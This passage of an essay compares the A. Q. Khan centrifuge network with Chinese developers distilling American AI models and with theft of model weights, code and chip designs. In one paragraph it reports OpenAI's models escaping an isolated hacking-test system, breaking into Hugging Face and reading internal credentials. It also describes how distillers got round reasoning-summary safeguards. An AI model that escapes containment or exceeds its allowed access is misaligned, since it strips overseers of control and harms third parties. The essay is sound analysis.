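Libya got less from the network despite spending more on it. A foreign expert began helping its technicians develop a centrifuge in the early 1980s, but they had no working machine when the expert left in 1992. In January 1984, Khan offered to sell Libya his technology. A senior Libyan official heard what it would require and decided that the country lacked the people and industry for it.

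The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya bought centrifuge drawings and components in 1991 but came to feel that it had overpaid. A United Nations embargo then interrupted the deal. Much of the equipment stayed in a warehouse in Dubai, and the network resold it to Iran. In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Its engineers ran one successfully in October 2000 and began to assemble small cascades, but never finished them.

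Libya ordered 10,000 of the newer machines anyway. A Malaysian company made many of the parts, believing they were for the oil and gas industry, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, and that December Libya renounced its weapons program.

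The inspectors who arrived in January 2004 found the parts for the newer centrifuges in unopened boxes. Libya had received no rotating parts for these machines, so it could not have assembled a complete one. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) adds that Libya had received a uranium-processing plant without instructions. Foreign experts had taught Libyan engineers welding, quality control and other skills, but the Libyans said nobody had given them practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge.

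| Country | First drawings from Khan | First working machine | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | December 1975 | 1978 | Enough uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s |
| Iran | 1987 | End of the 1990s | Almost 3,000 machines in place by November 2007 |
| Libya | January 1991 | October 2000 | No enriched uranium |

Pakistan was by far the fastest of the three programs. The drawings can't explain its speed, because Iran and Libya bought versions of the same designs. Pakistan had Khan, who had spent three years among people who built centrifuges, and it could buy good parts from Urenco's own suppliers. It also gave him a laboratory with a single task, while Iran at first assigned three people. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, writes that part of what any nuclear program knows is tacit, and MacKenzie and Spinardi base their argument about bomb design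 on the same point. Libya, with its purchases in boxes, is a good example of a program that had bought everything except tacit knowledge.

### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case to judge. Khan made at least 13 visits there, during which his laboratory obtained help with a missile. Investigators suspect that he provided centrifuge technology in exchange. He reportedly admitted to sending designs, a small number of assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more. In February 2004 President George W. Bush said that the network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs, components and sometimes whole centrifuges (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*). That year China still doubted that North Korea had an enrichment program at all. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant, though that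 does not show how much of its technology came from Khan.

Khan confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February 2004 and said that he had started the sales himself. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him and put him under house arrest. Pakistan's government maintained that it had known nothing, which is difficult to accept in full because military officers worked at Khan's laboratory and travelled with him to North Korea. The laboratory had also published technical papers on centrifuges since 1987, with details that Western governments would have kept secret. In 1999 the government advertised centrifuges among the nuclear equipment that Pakistani organisations could export.

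### The Chinese warhead design in Libya

Around the end of 2001 the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The documents reportedly came from China and had Chinese notes in the margins. Another note read "Munir's bomb would be bigger", probably a gibe at A. Q. Khan's rival. Laufer says that in the early 1980s Khan acquired blueprints of a bomb China tested in 1966.

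The design had therefore passed from China to Pakistan and from Pakistan to Libya. Some of it may have come originally from Los Alamos, through the Soviet lecture notes that China's designers started from. But those designers did their own calculations, so the Libyan papers were hardly a copy of an American design. The Soviet officials who decided in 1958 what to tell Beijing could not have imagined that Libya might benefit, and China had no control over what Pakistan's scientists did with its blueprints.

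Libya said that it had not used the documents or even checked whether they were credible. This surprised the inspectors, given how much Libya was spending on centrifuges, but they found no weapons work and judged that Libya could not have made the components. They were more worried to learn that members of the network that sold the documents had a good deal of information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it in electronic form. Khan's associates could copy a disk as often as they liked, without the courier Fuchs had needed for each bundle of papers. The governments that broke up the network could seize centrifuges, but they could not be sure they had found every copy of the files.

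### Could these countries have managed without help?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. If he is right, Khan's theft and sales mattered less than they appear to. Kemp studied the histories of about twenty centrifuge programs, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and read formerly secret American and British assessments.

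Accounts of Kemp's results differ slightly. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment plants without outside help and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programs and found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". The two counts may measure different things, since a small team can still have foreign help. On either count, about two-thirds of the cases support his argument.

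An older American study, which the National Security Archive has published, partly supports his view. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant large enough for a few weapons, but would need help from a more experienced country to do it quickly.

Iraq is the best example for people who stress foreign assistance. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, its centrifuge program began in 1987 with an old Beams-type design obtained in the United States. By early 1988 Iraq was having trouble making the parts and running the machines, so it turned to a German company. German experts who had worked on Urenco's technology then supplied much better blueprints. Khan's network also offered help in 1990, but the Iraqis apparently suspected a trap. War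 ended the program in 1991, before it had a working plant.

Kemp could reply that Iraq began with the wrong machine, Beams's centrifuge. The Manhattan Project had abandoned that design in 1944, and Zippe's improvements had been in public reports since the late 1950s. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed at that because of their own institutions. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and North Korea all accepted help, but that does not prove they needed it, since a government in a hurry has an obvious reason to buy a design even if it could develop one itself.

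A better objection to the word "unaided" is that a country that builds a centrifuge from Zippe's published reports is still using somebody else's work, even though it has had no foreign help in the sense that Kemp and Jenkins mean. Kemp's count therefore shows that many countries did not need a thief or a secret supplier, but not when they would have had centrifuges if the groups in the Soviet Union and Virginia had never built one.

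Pakistan could probably have built centrifuges without Khan's drawings, as Kemp argues, but Union Carbide was probably right that it would have taken longer. Any estimate of the delay is a guess. Steenbeck and Zippe needed about six years to develop a reliable machine, and Pakistan could have started from their results, so the theft may have saved only a few years. But Iran took more than a decade even with drawings, and a Pakistani program without Khan might have been just as slow.

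In a talk summarized by the Wilson Center, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis said that until the mid-1990s most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for developing countries. He thinks this belief, more than a general failure of controls, allowed the programs linked to Khan to go unnoticed for so long.

Kemp would keep export controls because they force a country to solve its own technical problems, which takes time, and make the best machines harder to build. But he thinks governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons. Pakistan had a motive to build them, since it had lost a war to India in 1971 and India exploded a nuclear device three years later.

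## Training rival AI models on a leading model's answers

A. Q. Khan got his centrifuge drawings by working for a Dutch firm with access to them. A company can copy a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, from its own office. It needs only the frontier model's answers to train its own model, a method called distillation.

In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale and of making this the core of their strategy. If the agencies are right, Chinese developers would be much further behind without the models that American companies built and sold access to.

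### From questions to a trained model

A language model takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict trillions of tokens of existing text, which takes a great deal of compute (chips and computing time). In post-training, they make it a useful assistant by training it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (reinforcement learning). Distillation mostly replaces work in post-training.

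Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A typical campaign has four steps:

1. The follower collects prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as finding faults in software.
2. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets its computers send thousands of requests automatically.
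3. It stores the answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running each piece of code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

Suppose the teacher answers a sum with "12", and the student had given that token a probability of 10 per cent. The training software calculates a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here is 2.3. It then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to reduce the penalty. Once the student gives "12" a probability of 80 per cent, the penalty is 0.2. The software repeats this for every token of every answer.

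Answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The student can then learn the steps as well as the result. American companies therefore usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and much of the effort in recent campaigns has gone into recovering the full text.

A developer can also use a leading model to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other companies used American models to write practice tasks.

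### What the student learns

Early experiments suggested that distillation transferred style more than ability. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better pre-trained model than from more imitation.

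Distilling a model that reasons step by step works much better. DeepSeek compared two copies of an open model with 32 billion weights for its paper on R1, the model that made the company famous in January 2025. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, while the copy improved by reinforcement learning alone solved 47 per cent.

In DeepSeek's experiment, a small student model learned from a much stronger teacher that belonged to the same company. A developer whose own model is already close to the teacher probably gains less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from the company's own distillation research, which used fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected, but it does not say how large the gains were. Measuring the effect properly would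 require training two frontier models, one with American models' answers and one without, and no company has much reason to pay for that.

A follower that uses distillation still has to pre-train a capable student, which takes chips, data and engineers. It does not get the teacher's weights or safeguards, and the student learns only what the answers contain. Anthropic warns that a student can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention those subjects, because general reasoning carries over, while the teacher's training to refuse harmful requests does not.

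Distillation is in one respect the reverse of nuclear espionage. Khan's customers got designs but little of the tacit knowledge needed to use them. A distilled model acquires some of the leading model's skill, but its developers may learn very little about how the leader produced that skill.

### When it breaks the rules

Distillation is routine in the AI industry. Developers distill their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and many train on the answers of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that every AI lab uses the method and that American labs also distill Chinese models.

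American companies' terms of use generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers without permission, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. To get around these restrictions, Chinese developers buy access from proxy services, which they call transfer stations. These services open accounts with false identities and pay with fake or stolen credit cards, or use access keys stolen from other customers. Fedasiuk would have the United States punish this fraud but not distillation itself, since a ban would be unenforceable when anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

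Theft is harder to distinguish from legitimate use when a developer gets the answers without dealing with the American company. Some transfer stations record their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Text written by American models is also common on the web, and any developer may collect it without knowing. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. Such traces can show that a model learned from American answers, but not whether its developer stole them, bought them or found them online.

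### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sent a memo about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities and said it had detected new, disguised methods of doing so (Taipei Times, 2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically and used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

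DeepSeek had already answered part of this charge when the journal Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model underlying R1 was trained on web pages that might contain text from other companies' models.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models, of conducting another 28.8 million through more than 25,000 accounts. Its September report covered seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers.

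| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
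| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, had bought recorded conversations from data vendors.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this because only Anthropic has the records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China. But OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, and Anthropic's reports embarrass it by showing how often people got past its controls.

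We cannot tell from the totals how many training examples each company obtained. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

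### The September advisory

The US government first made the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about it. The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI gave the fullest official version on 8 September.

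*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies write that these companies have taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. They list the American models that several of the companies used and the abilities they wanted, such as coding and mathematics. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, "not a supplement" to it.

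The agencies infer that last point from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The campaigns' size shows that the companies thought American models' answers were worth a lot of effort, but not how good their own models would have been without them. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than a few billion. Post-training needs far less text, so billions of well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal, but they could not replace the rest of the work.

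The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Beijing rejected the advisory within a day. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Foreign Ministry called the claims smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that companies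 used false identities to do it.

### The dates in the case against DeepSeek

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 on 20 January 2025. But DeepSeek later released new versions under the same names, which explains most of the discrepancy in dates.

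| DeepSeek version | Release | American models on the list that had come out since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024 and January 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both already available |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

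Later versions could therefore have used every model in the table, but the agencies' dates are still wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek cannot have distilled them by the middle of the year. The list also includes a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI did not use in exactly that form. These errors suggest that the agencies compiled the list without much care, though the accusation could still be true.

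DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up, but the list gives very little information about how DeepSeek built it. The only listed models certainly available in time, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, did not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's first model that did, o1, is not listed, and OpenAI hid its full reasoning from customers. DeepSeek may well have used OpenAI's answers for other parts of R1's training, but the agencies' evidence is much stronger for the versions that followed R1.

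### Could Fable 5 have shaped Kimi K3?

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was the largest open-weight model yet, and Moonshot claimed that it was competitive with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. According to Fortune (2026), many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Six days after the launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Fable. The September advisory also states that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

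Moonshot had little time to do so. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, only 37 days before K3 appeared. According to a notice reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Fable was therefore available for about 18 days before K3 launched.

K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot must have done nearly all of its pre-training before Fable existed, but it could have used Fable's answers in post-training. MiniMax took only a day to redirect its campaign to a new Claude model. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July average about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected about 4.5 million exchanges in 18 days if it had sent everything to Fable, which is more than Anthropic's entire February report attributed to Moonshot.

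But Anthropic's account suggests that Moonshot sent Fable far less than that. Anthropic writes that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus, an older and cheaper line of Claude models, and that only one of the distillation cases involved Fable. That case appears to be Z.ai's, because Anthropic describes Z.ai trying to distill Fable's hacking abilities and giving up. The US agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. Based on the public evidence, Fable could have improved K3's finishing touches, but Opus probably contributed more, and neither can account for the whole model.

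### How much copying explains

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers quickly objected to the claims about K3, citing the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud, but he thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work on large teams of cooperating AI agents to its own engineers. He thinks ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

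K3's size supports his view. No quantity of borrowed answers is enough to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot also needed a great deal of compute and engineers who could keep an enormous training run stable. DeepSeek's method for R1 has also worked for other groups, which used the published description to teach smaller models to reason by reinforcement learning, without a teacher model's answers.

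On the opposing side, Just Security says China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Fedasiuk would agree with that sentence. The two sides differ over how much copying contributed, and there is little evidence on that question. Anthropic says the advances depend "in significant part" on American models, a weaker claim than the agencies' "critical core". It also argues that companies need advanced chips to distill on a large scale. If so, the effects of compute and copying are hard to separate, because a company with more chips can make more use of the answers it collects.

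The companies' behaviour is some evidence that American models' answers are valuable. Alibaba probably would not have run thousands of false accounts, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, if it could have got the same results as cheaply at home. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic thinks it did so to collect the conversations. Some of these companies also used Claude as an assistant to write software and design training tasks, which speeds up a developer's work even if none of Claude's answers are used to train a model.

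Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers months of post-training work and a lot of money. They would still have built capable models without it, though somewhat later or with less polish in areas such as coding and tool use. The Soviet project similarly used stolen documents to skip some trial and error, but still had to build the reactors itself.

### How far behind Chinese models are

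To express the lead in time, analysts usually find an earlier American model that scores about as well as the Chinese one and compare the release dates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used its own tests to do this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This put Z.ai about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

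K3 came out a month later and was stronger. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged it at least four months behind the best American models, with a median guess of six. He called it "somewhat distilled" and thought it had come closer to them in post-training than in pre-training, as one would expect if Moonshot had trained it on American models' answers. He based his assessment on published scores and early reports, before many people had been able to try the model.

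SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. By its approximate figures, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 after R1's release, and 9 points that November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 led K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158. The best American score had risen from about 142 to 163 in the 17 months before Fable's release, a little over a point a month. At that pace, American models would have reached K3's level about four months before Fable, so K3 was roughly five months behind when it appeared.

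These methods agree fairly well on a lead of four to six months in the summer of 2026, but they share some weaknesses. They cover only released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released. A distilled model may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, as Mowshowitz suspects of K3, in which case the real lead is longer. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores don't show how much of Chinese developers' progress is their own and how much came from distillation.

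### After companies tightened access

Anthropic has strengthened its defences several times, and each time Chinese developers have looked for a way round them. Instead of Claude's full reasoning, it began sending customers a summary and a coded reference that its own systems could later use to look up the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Another company tried more than twelve thousand differently worded requests to find ones that made Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

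Similarly, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic had counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges up to 5 June, but over 151 million for May to July. At least 122 million therefore came after 5 June, unless Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

Some measures worked. Z.ai gave up on Fable because the safeguards against hacking requests spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Even if one company protects its model, a rival can still train on another that is nearly as good. This is one reason the NSA, CISA and FBI want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts. The agencies also recommend quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers, though they note that Chinese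 companies already check for such tampering. A company that did this would also risk giving bad answers to honest customers it wrongly suspected.

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that any restriction short of a ban will do much. Students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China also buy American AI through resellers called transfer stations, often at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by selling their customers' conversations to AI developers. If Anthropic demands a live identity check, agents will travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass it. The market would exist even if no company wanted to distill anything, and its profits pay for the methods that distillers use.

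Uren thinks penalizing particular companies is more promising, but doubts that Washington will risk its relations with Beijing to do it. Reuters reported in June that the US government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel.

Withdrawing a model from sale stops distillation. The export controls of June 2026 probably kept Chinese developers from distilling Fable, as Uren says, but only because they kept nearly everyone else from using it too. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A company that withheld all its best models from the public would lose most of the customers whose payments it needs to develop the next one.

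## Theft of model weights, code and methods from AI companies

A company can stop rivals from distilling a model by not selling access to it, but someone who gets into the company's systems could copy the model itself. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that models still in testing are the most serious target because they are more advanced than anything on sale. A thief might also take a company's training methods and code, or the designs of its chips and data centers.

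### What a thief would gain

Stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint. The thief skips the training run, which is usually the most expensive step, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Weights also make distillation more effective, because someone who holds them can see the probability the model assigned to every possible token, while a customer sees only the text of its answers.

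Using the model still takes compute. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up two terabytes, which ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each could just hold. A few more chips would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapon designers, but a thief who wanted to run millions of copies at once would need an enormous number. Anthropic says Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. If so, China could understand a stolen model but not use it as widely as its owner does. The Cipher Brief piece argues that Chinese companies could bypass American chip controls by distilling a stolen model into smaller ones. Distillation also takes chips, so it would not avoid the controls entirely, but smaller models would make a limited supply go further.

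A stolen model also loses its value much faster than a stolen bomb. Chinese developers were four to six months behind in the summer of 2026, so stealing the best American model of that summer would have saved them about half a year. To keep up afterwards, they would have needed the methods, people and additional compute to improve it as fast as its owner was improving its successor.

The exception would be a model good enough at AI research to speed up the thief's own work. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes such a theft. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) recalls that China is six months behind in the scenario in mid-2026 and two months behind after stealing a leading model, but then progresses more slowly because it lacks compute. These numbers are fictional, but they illustrate how a theft could shorten a lead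 without ending it.

Training methods and code keep their value longer than weights, because they help with the next model as well as the present one. They are also far smaller. An idea that halves the cost of training may fit into a few sentences, which an employee can memorize. The thief would still need compute, training data and engineers who could make the idea work. But knowing which approach has succeeded can save a program from trying several others, as Kurchatov found with plutonium.

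Designs for chips and data centers are the furthest from a finished model. A chip design suits a particular factory's manufacturing process, so a thief without access to a comparable factory would be in much the same position as Libya with its centrifuge drawings. The software that makes thousands of chips work together is easier to use, because engineers can adapt it to chips they already have.

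### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft was of chip and data-center designs. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that combines them into a supercomputer. The seven categories of secrets in the indictment did not include model weights.

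By June 2022 Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and the next year he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting what Google had built. He downloaded the Google files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025 to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A jury convicted him of all fourteen on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

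The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. A theft counts as economic espionage only if the thief intended or knew that it would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage counts, but let the theft counts stand. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent program, in which he promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But he applied in late 2023, after uploading the files. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

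Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

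Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. Beijing strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

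The case is a poor guide to what a determined intelligence service could do, because Ding seems to have worked mainly for himself and without much skill. Even so, he copied confidential files for about a year and then kept his job for another eight months.

### Intrusions at OpenAI

Early in 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how the company designed its AI. OpenAI's executives told staff that April but did not tell the public, the police or the FBI, according to CryptoSlate's summary of a July 2024 New York Times report. The executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. The Times reported that the details came from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, and that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

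OpenAI therefore lost methods in the 2023 theft. Nobody has published the stolen messages, so outsiders can't judge how much they would have helped a rival. But researchers talking among themselves tend to mention what failed as well as what worked, and published papers often leave out the failures.

In May 2026 attackers hid malicious code in widely used software packages, and the devices they reached included those of two OpenAI employees. Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack* says the attackers got into some of the company's internal code and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that they reached its core intellectual property.

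Two months later a cybersecurity startup called Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, cites a Tom's Hardware report that Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude, reached OpenAI's internal code and submitted a harmless change to it as proof. Harjas infers that a state's hackers could easily steal the companies' secrets, and argues that the companies should not push AI further until they can keep those hackers out. The inference is reasonable for code, because a state has far more resources than a startup and would not stop at a harmless change. It is weaker for weights, which Hacktron is not known to have reached and which a company may guard much more closely.

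OpenAI's own models carried out another break-in that July. They escaped from an isolated system where the company was testing how well they could hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models entered Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitors the company's security. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. No rival is known to have gained anything from the break-ins, but OpenAI had built its defences mainly to stop people, not its own models.

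### No known theft of frontier weights by a state

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model.

Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a model belonging to Mistral, a French developer, was leaked by an employee of one of its customers. Neither model was the most capable of its time, but the companies could not recall the copies.

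The conduct of Chinese AI companies suggests that they had no stolen American weights in the summer of 2026. Alibaba would have had little reason to run more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months if it had a copy of the model. The Chinese government could still have stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers without telling the companies, much as Beria did not let Soviet physicists see the first British reports.

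Victims may also not know about a theft or not admit to it. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion quiet for more than a year. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* warned that skilled attackers may leave a hidden way back into a company. In the nuclear case, the United States did not identify Fuchs until September 1949, more than four years after he gave away the implosion design.

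### RAND's security levels

People who discuss how well AI companies protect their weights mostly use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND. The scale ranks defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic attempt |
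| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of the top operations by the most capable of those organisations |

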